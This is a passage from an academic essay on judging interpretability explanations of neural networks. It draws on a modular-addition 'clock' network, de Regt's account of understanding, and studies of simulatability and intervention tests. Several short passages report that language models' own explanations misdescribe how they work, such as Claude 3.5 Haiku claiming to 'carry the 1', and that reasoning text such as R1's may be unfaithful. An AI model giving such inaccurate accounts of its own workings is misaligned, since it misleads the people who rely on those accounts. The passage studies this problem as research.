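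The representation is the formula for the scores, together with the steps that lead to it. The choice of representation can make a network much easier or harder to understand. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a similar network that multiplies modulo 113. It looks like a jumble when described with the frequencies that suit addition, because nearly all of them play a part. But every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying powers means adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵ = 243, which is 17 modulo 113. Placing each number on the circle according to its exponent shows that this network is also a clock.

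The audience is whoever has to use the formula. Nanda and colleagues do not specify an audience, but a reader who remembers school trigonometry is a reasonable choice.

Considerable evidence supports the formula's empirical adequacy. It accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network clearly worse, while deleting all the others made it slightly better. When the researchers removed the five frequencies from the layer of neurons, the network's loss, a penalty for giving the right answer too little probability, rose to 5.27, compared with about 4.73 for random guessing. Still, the formula leaves 5 per cent of the variation unexplained, and because deleting the other frequencies improved performance, it describes a network that adds slightly better than the trained one.

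The explanation also had a gap, which Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. Nanda and colleagues had described the inputs and outputs of the layer of neurons, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. In a related network, Yip and colleagues found that each neuron contributes something like one thin rectangle under a curve, and that the rectangles add up to the required cosine. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, later showed for simpler two-layer networks that single neurons give noisy signals, and that neurons sharing a frequency cancel one another's errors. These findings don't change which answer the formula predicts, but if the phenomenon to be explained had been how the neurons multiply, the 2023 explanation would not have covered it.

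The explanation is internally consistent if it never implies two different answers to the same sum. It passes because 113 is prime. No wrong answer is a whole number of turns from the right one at any of the five frequencies, so only the right answer gets a full 1 from each. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 4 would have the same angle at frequency 4, so an explanation that used only this frequency could not consistently include the claim that the network always finds the right hour.

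Papers about this network usually leave the audience unstated. Yip and colleagues credit Nanda and colleagues with a "human-intuitive algorithm", and Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call a rival algorithm "less intuitive, but comprehensible". Neither team says which humans it means or checks whether any of them can use the explanation. Yip and colleagues measure understanding of a layer without reference to a reader, by how little computation it takes to verify a description of the layer on all inputs. Papers often leave the phenomenon vague too, since promising to reverse-engineer an algorithm does not specify which behaviour the algorithm should explain. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, observe more broadly that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation.

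### Five questions and a set of dials

Under CIR, the formula is intelligible to readers who can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. They should be able to answer questions such as these:

1. Does the correct answer get a different score for 61 + 69 than for 60 + 70? It does not, because only the combined angle matters, and the two sums have the same one.
2. What happens if someone removes every frequency except 14? The right answer still comes first, but so narrowly that a small disturbance could put another number ahead.
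3. When the network makes a mistake, is it likely to be off by one? Probably not, since a single step changes every angle a lot.
4. What would the network answer if someone moved the first number's angle forward by one step at all five frequencies? It would answer 18 instead of 17. If they did this at only one frequency, the other four would still favour 17.
5. Why does the network get pairs right that it never saw? It has learned angles for each number, and it can combine any two of them.

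Some evidence supports the second answer. McCracken and colleagues found that networks can learn to add with a single frequency but rarely do. When they do, the correct sum scores only slightly higher than the next-best one.

Someone who has never studied trigonometry could copy out the formula correctly and still be unable to answer these questions. They would need a calculator to find out whether cos(w(a+b−c)) gives a particular answer a high or low score. They therefore fail CIR, and although it is only a sufficient condition, it is hard to see how else they could use the formula.

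Suppose the same person gets a picture of five dials, each with 113 marks and one hand, like a clock. Adding 1 moves every hand forward one step, which is 14 marks on the first dial, 35 on the second, and 41, 42 and 52 on the others. Each mark is labelled with the number of steps that would bring the hand there from zero. To add 60 and 70, the person moves every hand 60 steps from zero and then 70 more. The network's answer is the number whose marks are closest to the hands on all five dials taken together.

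On the first dial, the hand ends at mark 12, the mark for 17. The mark for 25 is next to it, at 11, so anyone who could see only this dial might easily confuse the two numbers. On the second dial, 17 is at mark 30 and 25 is almost opposite, at mark 84. The person can now answer the second question by imagining that four of the dials are missing. They can also answer the third, because one step moves every hand by at least 14 marks, so 18 is not close to 17 on any dial. To answer the other three questions, they need only the idea that turns add up.

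*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes a similar change for its readers, describing the algorithm as representing numbers by rotations and then composing the rotations. Physicists do this too. De Regt and colleagues mention Stephen Hawking's account of black hole radiation, in which pairs of particles appear near the hole. This account is not very rigorous, but such pictures help introduce difficult ideas to newcomers.

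The dials and the formula describe the same circuit, so only the audience clause, not adequacy or consistency, can explain why one works for this reader and the other does not. The dials show that 25 is a close rival on the first dial, but not that its score is 0.998. An engineer who wanted to know how much noise the network could tolerate would still need the cosines.

### A list of weights, a heat map and a sentence

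A full list of the network's weights reproduces every output exactly, including the 5 per cent of variation that the formula misses. It is as adequate as a description can be, and it is consistent. But nobody could answer the five questions by reading 227,000 numbers. People disagree about whether such a list is already an explanation, but it would fail CUP\* either way because it is not intelligible to anyone.

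A heat map over the inputs has only two numbers to colour. SHAP gives each input the average change in the network's score when that input is fixed. When the inputs are 60 and 70, the network's score for 17 is 5. If only one input is fixed and the other could be any number, every sum is equally likely and the average score is 0, the same as when neither is fixed. Whichever input is fixed second therefore adds the full 5, and averaging over the two orders gives each input 2.5.

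This result is correct, and anyone can correctly conclude from it that the answer depends on both numbers. But the map for the correct answer looks the same for all 12,769 pairs. It would also look the same for a network that subtracts, or for one that has memorised every answer. So it cannot explain why this network gets unseen pairs right. It could still help to explain a different phenomenon, such as why changing either number changes the answer.

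The sentence "it learned addition" needs correcting before it is adequate, because ordinary addition gives 130 for 60 and 70. With "modulo 113" added, it matches almost everything the network does, and a child could use it to predict the answers. But as an explanation of why the network adds unseen pairs correctly, it only restates that the network can add. It does usefully rule out memorisation, but it does not help with the second, third or fourth question.

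| Description | Empirically adequate? | Internally consistent? | Intelligible to whom? | Explains the correct answers on unseen pairs? | Meets CUP\*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The circuit | Yes, closely but not perfectly | Yes | As a formula, readers with trigonometry; as dials, most people | Yes | Yes, for those readers |
| Full list of weights | Yes, exactly | Yes | Nobody | Disputed | No |
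| Heat map over the inputs | Yes, but it implies very little | Yes | Most people | No | No |
| "It learned addition" | Yes, with "modulo 113" | Yes | Nearly everyone | No, it restates them | No |

The intelligibility requirement, the most distinctive part of de Regt's account, rules out only the list of weights. The heat map and the sentence "it adds modulo 113" are easier to use than the circuit, but they fail because CUP\* also requires an explanation of the phenomenon. De Regt's notion of explanation is broad enough that a lenient judge might accept the sentence because it connects the network's behaviour to arithmetic. Stating the phenomenon precisely prevents this. If the phenomenon were only "the network outputs 17 for 60 and 70", the sentence would be a fairly good explanation.

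### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong and colleagues asked whether similar networks always learn the same algorithm. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and varied how much the networks could use attention, the part of a transformer that sets how strongly it draws on each input. Networks with ordinary attention mostly seemed to add angles, as Nanda and colleagues had described. Networks with attention held constant mostly learned a different algorithm. Zhong and colleagues named the first algorithm the clock and the second the pizza.

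A pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between the two inputs. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. The method works less well when the two inputs lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre, where all the slices meet.

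The score for c at each frequency is again cos(w(a+b−c)), but multiplied by the size of cos(w(a−b)/2), which shrinks as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. Modulo 113, 60 + 70 and 63 + 67 both give 17. A clock network gives the correct answer the same score for both sums, but in a pizza network frequency 14 would contribute 0.731 for 60 and 70 and only 0.014 for 63 and 67, which lie almost exactly opposite each other on that frequency's circle. Other frequencies have to make up for the small contribution. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4 per cent.

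The clock explanation can therefore be correct for the network that Nanda and colleagues studied and wrong for another that does the same task equally well. Someone who had learned the dials would give the wrong answer to the first question about a pizza network. Applying CUP\* would not have revealed this problem, because the criterion applies to the explanation of a given phenomenon and doesn't cover how far that explanation extends. The description of the phenomenon therefore has to specify which network or class of networks it concerns.

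The class may be smaller than the early results suggested. Nanda and colleagues varied the size of the clock and the number of layers, and found variants of their algorithm in every network that they trained with weight decay, a standard method of keeping weights small, and that learned to handle unseen pairs. But Zhong and colleagues classified only about a third of their one-layer networks as circular, although their threshold was strict. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

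Later work has also questioned the division into clocks and pizzas. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of trained networks and found that the first layer of neurons receives almost the same information in both kinds. That information is the sum of two points on a circle, as in a pizza. This was true even of a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock in its original form is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

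Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues have strong evidence against two sharply separate algorithms, but their figures still show differences between the two designs. One of the measures from 2023 compares how the output responds to small changes in each input. In the original examples, the two responses were 99 per cent alike in the pizza design and 33 per cent alike in the clock design. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that this measure does not always separate the designs, but they rate the overall difference it shows as very strong. A range of mixtures seems more likely than two distinct algorithms or a single one.

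This puts the middle step of the 2023 explanation in doubt. The network does place its inputs on circles, and the formula still accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in its scores. But attention probably does less of the multiplying than Nanda and colleagues thought, and the neurons do more. A reader can use the dials to predict the network's answers as well as before, but may go wrong when using them to predict what the first neurons receive. Replacing parts of the network does not settle which explanation is right either, because more than one can pass such a test. Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with fairly complicated waves and lost no accuracy, and McCracken and colleagues did the same with simpler waves in networks of the same design.

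McCracken and colleagues propose a more general description that covers clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that lie close together on its dial, and the correct answer is the number that belongs to all the groups. For 60 + 70, frequency 14 leaves 17, 25, 33 and a few others, frequency 35 eliminates 25, and frequency 52 counts against 33. This description answers the second and third questions for all these networks. It does not answer the first, because a reader can't tell whether 63 + 67 is harder for a network than 60 + 70 without knowing which algorithm the network uses.

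## Testing whether people can use an explanation

Someone who knows only the dials will conclude that a pizza network gives the correct answer the same score for 63 + 67 as for 60 + 70. This follows from the dials, but the network's two scores differ. An examiner should therefore accept the conclusion when marking it against the explanation but reject it when marking it against the network.

A test based on CIR checks people's answers against what the explanation implies, whether or not those implications are true. Interpretability researchers more often check answers against the model's actual outputs. They measure simulatability, which is how well someone with an explanation can predict the model's outputs on new inputs.

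An explanation can do well on simulatability for reasons that have little to do with understanding. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carries the 1 lets a pupil predict every sum the model gets right, even though the model adds differently. Someone with a computer and all of a network's weights can predict every output by running the network. Unless the test limits their tools, they get a perfect score without meeting CIR, which rules out exact calculation.

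### How different failures produce the same score

Suppose an explanation implies a yes-or-no answer to each of ten questions about a model, and seven of these answers match what the model does. A reader works out nine of the ten implied answers correctly and gets one backwards. If the mistake falls on one of the seven matching answers, the reader agrees with the model on six questions. If it falls on one of the other three, the reader's error cancels the explanation's, and the reader agrees with the model on eight. When the mistake is equally likely to fall on any question, the reader agrees with the model on 6.6 questions on average.

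In general, let i be the probability that people read the explanation correctly, and r the probability that what it implies matches the model. If misreadings and mismatches are independent, people agree with the model on a yes-or-no question with probability

ir + (1 − i)(1 − r)

The product ir covers the cases where the reading and the explanation are both right, and (1 − i)(1 − r) covers those where two errors cancel. Swapping the values of i and r doesn't change the result.

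| i (reading) | r (match with the model) | Agreement with the model | Agreement if everyone read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

The first two cases both give 66 per cent agreement, so that figure alone cannot distinguish them, but they need different remedies. With i at 0.9 and r at 0.7, a clearer diagram could raise agreement to 70 per cent at most, and raising it further would require a better explanation. With i at 0.7 and r at 0.9, teaching people to read the existing diagram could raise agreement to 90 per cent. When i is 0.5, readers are guessing, so agreement stays at 50 per cent even if the explanation is perfect. In the extreme case in the last row, people consistently misread an explanation that is mostly wrong, and so predict the model slightly better than in the first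 two cases.

Researchers can separate i from r by marking the same answers against both keys. The share of answers that agree with the explanation is i. If i is 0.9 and agreement with the model is 0.66, the formula gives an r of 0.7. Researchers can also measure r without readers by comparing the explanation with the network. Wilkenfeld argues in *Muddy understanding* that accuracy and ability are independent scales for assessing someone's understanding, which is a philosophical reason to keep the scores separate.

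Readers are unlikely to satisfy the independence assumption exactly. When an explanation implies something odd, people may distrust it and go with their own guess. They then depart from the explanation mostly where it is wrong, so their answers agree with the model's behaviour more often than the formula predicts. The formula also assumes that the explanation implies an answer to every question. Many explanations leave some questions unanswered, and on those people have nothing to read correctly or incorrectly.

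### Heat maps, rules and examples

Four studies from 2020 to 2022 tested the kinds of explanation that were common before chatbots. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi et al., 2020) compared people who saw heat maps with people who did not. The maps helped participants notice some of the image features that influenced the network, but barely helped them predict its output for new images.

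Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had people predict a model's behaviour before and after they saw explanations. They tested five methods on text and tables and found clear benefits in only two cases. LIME helped with tables, and a method that showed typical examples helped people predict how the model would respond to a changed input.

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa and colleagues, 2021) compared rules with examples as explanations of a system that advised people on managing diabetes. Rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. But both kinds of explanation led people to follow its advice even when the advice was wrong, and neither improved their decisions. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin and colleagues, 2022), the largest of the four studies, tested feature attributions on 1,150 participants in three realistic situations. How much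 a method helped varied widely between situations.

These results show that an explanation can look informative without helping people predict a model's behaviour. They do not show why, because none of them separates i from r. A heat map may fail because people misread it, because it highlights the wrong regions, or because it implies nothing about the next image. The SHAP map of the clock network fails for the last reason.

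### Predicting a language model's next answer

Language models can write explanations that almost anyone can follow, so people might use them more successfully. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with 28 volunteers and explanations written by GPT-4. They used yes-or-no questions that require background facts, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Participants saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. They then predicted it again while seeing GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. The instructions were to predict the model's answer rather than give their own opinion.

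Prediction accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent with the explanations. Hong and Roth tested seven kinds of follow-up with 100 questions each, so this is a gain of about 15 correct predictions out of 700. Chance alone could produce a difference this small. The abstract calls the improvement consistent, which is too strong, because the change ranged from a gain of six percentage points to a loss of two, depending on the kind of follow-up.

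The explanations helped most when the follow-up added a relevant fact, such as asking whether an animal makes a good pet given that it is a large wild tiger. Accuracy on these questions rose from 76 to 82 per cent. When the follow-up reversed an assumption behind the original question, accuracy rose only from 36 to 40 per cent. Both figures are below chance, so people's expectations of the model were systematically wrong, and the explanations hardly corrected them.

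Participants also wrote down their reasons. They did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. One explanation mentioned a programme that provides free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and a participant used this to judge whether the model would answer that few students are guaranteed lunch. This is close to what CIR requires, because the participant worked out what the explanation implied for a case the explanation did not mention.

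Other explanations misled people. One compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the model would call police officers dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that does not determine the model's next answer. A remark about mail carriers implies nothing definite about the police, so it is hard to say whether the participant misread the explanation or the explanation misdescribed the model. To measure i for explanations in ordinary language, researchers would have to decide in advance what each one implies and leave out questions on which it implies nothing.

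Studies that use AI systems as predictors often find larger gains, but Hong and Roth's AI judge matched the human participants' predictions only about 60 per cent of the time. The wording of an explanation can also affect how much it helps AI predictors. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that explanations written for users helped these predictors more than raw reasoning text about five times as long, but *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that fluent wording alone did not guarantee better predictions.

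### Which sentence made the difference?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell how a model uses its own written reasoning. They deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 produced for 15 school mathematics problems, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the new version differed in meaning, the later sentence depended on the deleted one. Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions. For each, they chose from four earlier sentences the only one whose removal would change a given later sentence.

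In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." It changed when the researchers deleted "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting the earlier sentence that restates the problem and mentions the 60 metres made no difference, although that sentence is a natural choice.

Participants chose correctly 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The best score was 48 per cent. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, but only 40 per cent of these majority answers were right. If people had failed to follow the text, their answers should have been more scattered. Their agreement suggests that they read it in much the same way, as they would read a person's reasoning, and that the model does not use it that way. In the formula, a low r is more likely to be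 the main problem than a low i.

But the deletion test measures changes in the model's text, which may change even when the model solves the problem the same way. For example, if the sentence about going step by step is deleted, the model may begin with a remark about planning and state the length of a sprint one sentence later. The study shows that people are bad at predicting these changes in the text, but not how well they could identify the facts the final answer depends on.

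### Trout's objection to the sense of understanding

People often accept an explanation because it seems to make things clear. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, the philosopher J. D. Trout (2002) argued that this sense of clarity is no sign that the explanation is true. He regards it as a kind of confidence and attributes it partly to two well-known biases: people tend to be surer of their judgements than their accuracy warrants, and to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it.

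Trout's examples come from the history of science. The ancient physician Galen explained melancholy as an effect of black bile, and presumably found this as satisfying as any modern doctor finds a correct diagnosis. Trout allows that the feeling sometimes accompanies good explanations, such as Darwin's account of species by natural selection. But the feeling is a valid sign of genuine understanding only if the explanation is accurate, and people need some other way to find out whether it is.

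Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, accepts that the feeling of understanding is unreliable but thinks Trout chose weak evidence for this. Trout relied on research into general overconfidence, which some psychologists have criticised, and cited no studies of explanations. Ylikoski instead cites experiments in which the psychologist Frank Keil and his colleagues asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they knew how various devices worked. The participants then wrote detailed explanations, answered questions that experts considered central, and read an expert's explanation. After each step, they rated their original knowledge again.

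The ratings fell sharply as people discovered how little they could explain. They did not fall in the same way when people rated their knowledge of facts, procedures or stories, so the illusion seems to be especially strong for explanations. Keil suggests that one cause is confusion between levels. Someone who knows that brakes stop a car may feel that they also know how brakes work. A reader of an attribution graph could make the same mistake, because knowing that a group of features stands for Texas can feel like knowing how the model uses those features in its computation.

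### De Regt's reply

de Regt (2004), in *Making sense of understanding*, took up Trout's challenge and defended a pragmatic conception of understanding that still bears on the aims of science. He developed the reply in *The epistemic value of understanding* (2009). According to Newman (2012), in *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, de Regt argued that someone who knows Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of air to its pressure, and the relevant conditions around a wing still lacks something if they cannot use this knowledge to explain why a plane stays up. The missing ingredient is a skill. A skill is different from a feeling, because other people can test it.

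Newman agrees that true beliefs are not enough for understanding. A novice can memorise Snell's law, which describes how light bends when it enters water, and know that it helps to explain rainbows, but still not see why rainbows follow from it.

But he thinks de Regt asks for too much. A passenger can follow an explanation of why planes stay up, and see how each step leads to the next, without being able to derive anything in aerodynamics. This is a fair objection to requiring people to construct explanations, but it is weaker against CIR, which only requires the passenger to recognise consequences, such as that a plane needs more lift when it carries more weight. A test for the users of an explanation should therefore not require them to construct a new one.

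Newman also complains that de Regt and Trout tell us how to identify understanding but not what it consists of. For testing, a good way to identify it is enough.

De Regt's reply removes the feeling of understanding from the test, but it does not answer Trout's concern about accuracy. Galen's followers could use the theory of bile to draw conclusions about their patients, so they had an ability as well as a feeling. In the formula, they had a high i and a low r. CUP excludes such cases because it requires empirical adequacy, but a test of only how fluently people reason with a theory would pass Galen's followers.

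### Confidence and accuracy

If Trout is right about the feeling of understanding and de Regt is right that ability is what counts, people's confidence should be a poor guide to how well they do. Hong and Roth's participants rated their confidence in their predictions from 1 to 5. The average rose from 3.21 without explanations to 4.38 with them, while accuracy rose by only two percentage points. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the same question a second time, but it did not come from a comparable improvement in prediction.

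Levy and colleagues also asked participants how well they expected to do, and found almost no correlation between their expectations and their scores. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the participants hardly differed in ability. Everyone scored close to chance, and over 50 questions luck alone would produce most of the differences between their scores.

Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, follows de Regt in proposing that we judge someone's understanding of a machine-learning system by how successfully they use it. Using it well includes knowing when to accept an answer. In a third study, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates DeepSeek R1's answers to hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, four of which were right, and earned a bonus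 for each correct judgement.

The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw R1's reasoning, and a third saw a summary of it. The fourth saw an argument that the answer was right, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote these arguments afterwards.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy | Rated as helpful |
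|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| R1's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

The last column shows how often people agreed that the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They agreed most often when they read arguments that another model had written after R1 had answered, and least often when they read R1's own reasoning. R1's written reasoning may not be faithful either, but R1 did produce it while working towards its answer. The result supports Trout, because people most often felt they understood R1 when they read text that R1 had not written.

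People trusted R1's answers far more when they found its reasoning helpful. In those cases they accepted the answer 86.7 per cent of the time and judged correctly 55.8 per cent of the time. When they did not find the reasoning helpful, they accepted 35.6 per cent of answers and judged correctly 66.7 per cent of the time. Their ratings were somewhat informative, since these figures imply that R1 was right in about 55 per cent of the cases where people found its reasoning helpful and about 44 per cent of the others. But the acceptance rate differed by 51 points between the two sets of cases, while R1's accuracy differed by only 11.

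R1's reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, a more favourable result than Palod and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning text persuades people without informing them. They also conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Those arguments lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about seven points, but each percentage rests on about 100 judgements, so a difference of that size could easily be chance. People shown those arguments were more accurate when they found the explanation helpful (64.0 per cent) than when they did not (50.9 per cent). So the feeling that an explanation is helpful may be less misleading when the explanation includes reasons for doubt.

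### What, why and what-if

If ability is what counts, a test has to specify which abilities. Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), including de Regt, propose three in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*. They start from CUP and CIT1 but ask how far a particular person or machine understands a phenomenon. This answers two of Lawler's objections to CUP by specifying who or what understands and by allowing for degrees of understanding.

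What-questions test whether someone has the relevant information. For the clock network, one could ask which frequencies it uses. Knowing these five numbers is necessary for more advanced reasoning about the network, but someone could memorise them without being able to do that reasoning.

Why-questions test whether someone can arrange information into an explanation. Barman and colleagues recommend contrastive questions, which ask why one thing happened rather than another, because people are less likely to have a ready-made answer. For instance, one could ask why the network answers 17 rather than 25 for 60 + 70. Someone who knows the dials can answer by comparing the positions of 17 and 25 on the first two dials.

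What-if questions test whether someone can infer how things would differ under other conditions. Barman and colleagues adapt this level from CIT1, but require inferences about changed circumstances where CIT1 requires recognising a theory's consequences. Some questions change a value within the system, such as the stiffness of a spring, and others interfere from outside, for example by breaking the spring. One could ask what would happen if the clock had 112 hours and the network still used frequency 14. Each step would then be an eighth of a turn, so 17 and 25 would share a mark on the first dial, which could no longer distinguish them. A reader who has only memorised what the dials look like for 113 hours would probably miss this.

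One could object that what-if questions are enough by themselves, since anyone who can answer them understands. Barman and colleagues reply that the easier what-questions and why-questions show how far someone has got. That is a good reason to keep them when testing a student or a machine that has to produce its own explanations. But people who have just been given an explanation can answer most what-questions and many why-questions by repeating it, so a test for them should rely mostly on what-if questions.

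Barman and colleagues count a what-if answer as correct if it is true of the phenomenon. The score therefore combines i and r, just as simulatability does. A person who reasons perfectly from a false explanation will get a low score, and nobody could tell from the score alone that the explanation was at fault. CIR requires marking the answers a second time, against what the explanation implies.

Barman and colleagues also suggest a way to measure what someone learns from a teacher. The student takes a test, talks to the teacher, and takes a second test on the same material with different questions. In an earlier proposal by Krenn and colleagues, a referee compares the teacher's and student's explanations, and the teacher is credited with understanding if the referee cannot tell them apart. Barman and colleagues object that the two could be equally wrong. Their design also improves on Hong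 and Roth's, in which people answered the same follow-up questions before and after seeing the explanation.

### Correct predictions without understanding

People can predict a model without using its explanation. Some of Hong and Roth's participants assumed that the model would give the same answer to a similar question, and they were often right. Others may know the subject and expect the model to know it too. A test can allow for this by measuring how well people predict without an explanation and counting only the improvement with one.

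In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) show how large this effect can be. They used language models instead of human participants to predict how another model would classify texts, for example by sorting biographies into those of dentists, physicians and surgeons. The classifying model had got half of the test cases wrong, so a predictor that always chose the true category would agree with it only half of the time.

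On several datasets, predictors that were given only the task and the category names agreed with the sorting model more than 70 per cent of the time. To do so, they must have reproduced at least 40 per cent of its mistakes, probably because ambiguous texts mislead both models in the same way. Adding explanations changed the predictions only slightly. In the test with the three medical professions, one method described the concept for dentists with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another used "Professor" and "Faculty" and counted that concept as evidence against the dentist category. Both methods received the same average score, 0.712.

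Replacing the names of the categories with labels such as "Class 0" prevents predictors from solving the task directly, but an explanation can then score well just by revealing the names. Poché and colleagues tried an explanation that consisted only of the name of the predicted category. Once it told the predictor that Class 0 meant "surgeon", the predictor could sort the texts by itself. This explanation beat every other concept-based method they tested, although it contained nothing about how the sorting model worked. They recommend including an explanation of this kind in every such test, so that researchers can see how much of a score comes from revealing the names. They also recommend using more cases in which the model makes mistakes, because a competent reader could guess most of its correct answers.

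These experiments used AI predictors, and people may make more or less use of explanations than AI predictors do. But the same problem arises for any audience when a model is good at a familiar task. On a test of simulatability, the sentence "it adds modulo 113" would probably score higher than the dials, which take longer to use and leave more room for mistakes. The result would be different if the test included questions about removing frequencies, because only the dials help people answer those questions.

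## Testing whether an explanation fits the model

How often an explanation matches a model depends on which of the explanation's implications people check. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carries the 1 when adding matches every sum the model gets right, but it could fail when someone changes a value inside the model. To apply CUP\*'s requirement of empirical adequacy to a neural network, we have to decide which observations an explanation must match.

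The least demanding reading counts only the network's outputs on inputs similar to those already tried. A stricter reading adds outputs on new kinds of input, such as longer texts or unfamiliar languages. The strictest also counts what happens when researchers change something inside the network. Anyone who has a model's weights can set any activation to any value and run the rest of the network from there, whereas physicists can rarely reset the speed of a single gas molecule. An explanation that claims to describe how a network computes its answers should hold under such changes.

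A tiny network that Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows why comparing outputs is not enough to test an explanation. The network computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One way to do this is to check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and return 1 if only the first is true. Another is to check separately for the pattern 1, 0 and the pattern 0, 1, and return 1 if either is present. Both methods give the same answers for all four possible pairs of inputs, so testing outputs cannot show which one the network uses.

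### How an intervention test works

Suppose an explanation claims that the network checks for "at least one" and "both", and that a certain group of neurons holds the result of the "both" check. Researchers can test this in five steps.

1. They run the network on one input, such as 1, 1. Here "at least one" is true and "both" is true, so the output is 0.
2. They run it on another input, such as 1, 0, and record the activations of the group. According to the explanation, these activations now stand for "both is false".
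3. They work out what the explanation implies if the recorded activations replace the original ones in the run on 1, 1. "At least one" would still be true and "both" would be false, so the output should be 1.
4. They run the network on 1, 1 again, put in the recorded activations, and let the later layers compute as usual.
5. They compare the output with the prediction.

The test is informative because someone who knew only that the network computes XOR would not expect the predicted output, which is the wrong XOR answer for the input 1, 1.

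An explanation's score is the share of interventions whose results it predicts correctly. For swaps like this one, researchers call the score interchange intervention accuracy.

A high score can be easy to get. With four inputs for the first run and four for the second, there are 16 possible swaps. The table compares the explanation, assumed to be right, with the claim that these neurons do nothing.

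| Swaps | Number | Output changes | "These neurons do nothing" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both" keeps its value | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| "Both" changes its value | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| All | 16 | 5 | 11 |

The false claim scores 11 out of 16, or 69 per cent, because most swaps don't change the value of "both". On the six that do, it scores one out of six, while the correct explanation scores six out of six. The other ten swaps are also useful, because if the output changed in any of them, the neurons would have to carry other information that affects it. Barez and colleagues describe a method called causal scrubbing that relies on this idea. It replaces activations with those from inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent, and checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

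A score therefore means little without a description of the interventions behind it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) defines the score as an average over stated ranges of inputs and interventions, and adds confidence intervals. The intervals are useful because an explanation that predicts 45 out of 50 randomly chosen interventions scores 90 per cent, but its long-run score could plausibly lie between about 79 and 96 per cent. On circuits in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, Asiaee's method shows that some apparent differences between interpretability methods have no statistical support.

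The result of a test can also depend on how researchers intervene. To find out whether a neuron contributes to an answer, they may set its value to zero or replace it with the neuron's value from another input. The neuron may never normally be zero, so setting it to zero may make the rest of the network respond unusually. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that the two techniques gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

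Tests of whole circuits have a related problem. Barez and colleagues count a circuit as causally necessary if removing it harms the behaviour, and as causally sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it carries activations from a corrupted input. But replacing those activations also changes the conditions in which the circuit works. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of circuits and finds that scores of this kind can favour the circuit that performs worse on held-out inputs. This happened with three ways of calculating the score.

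### When plausible explanations fail

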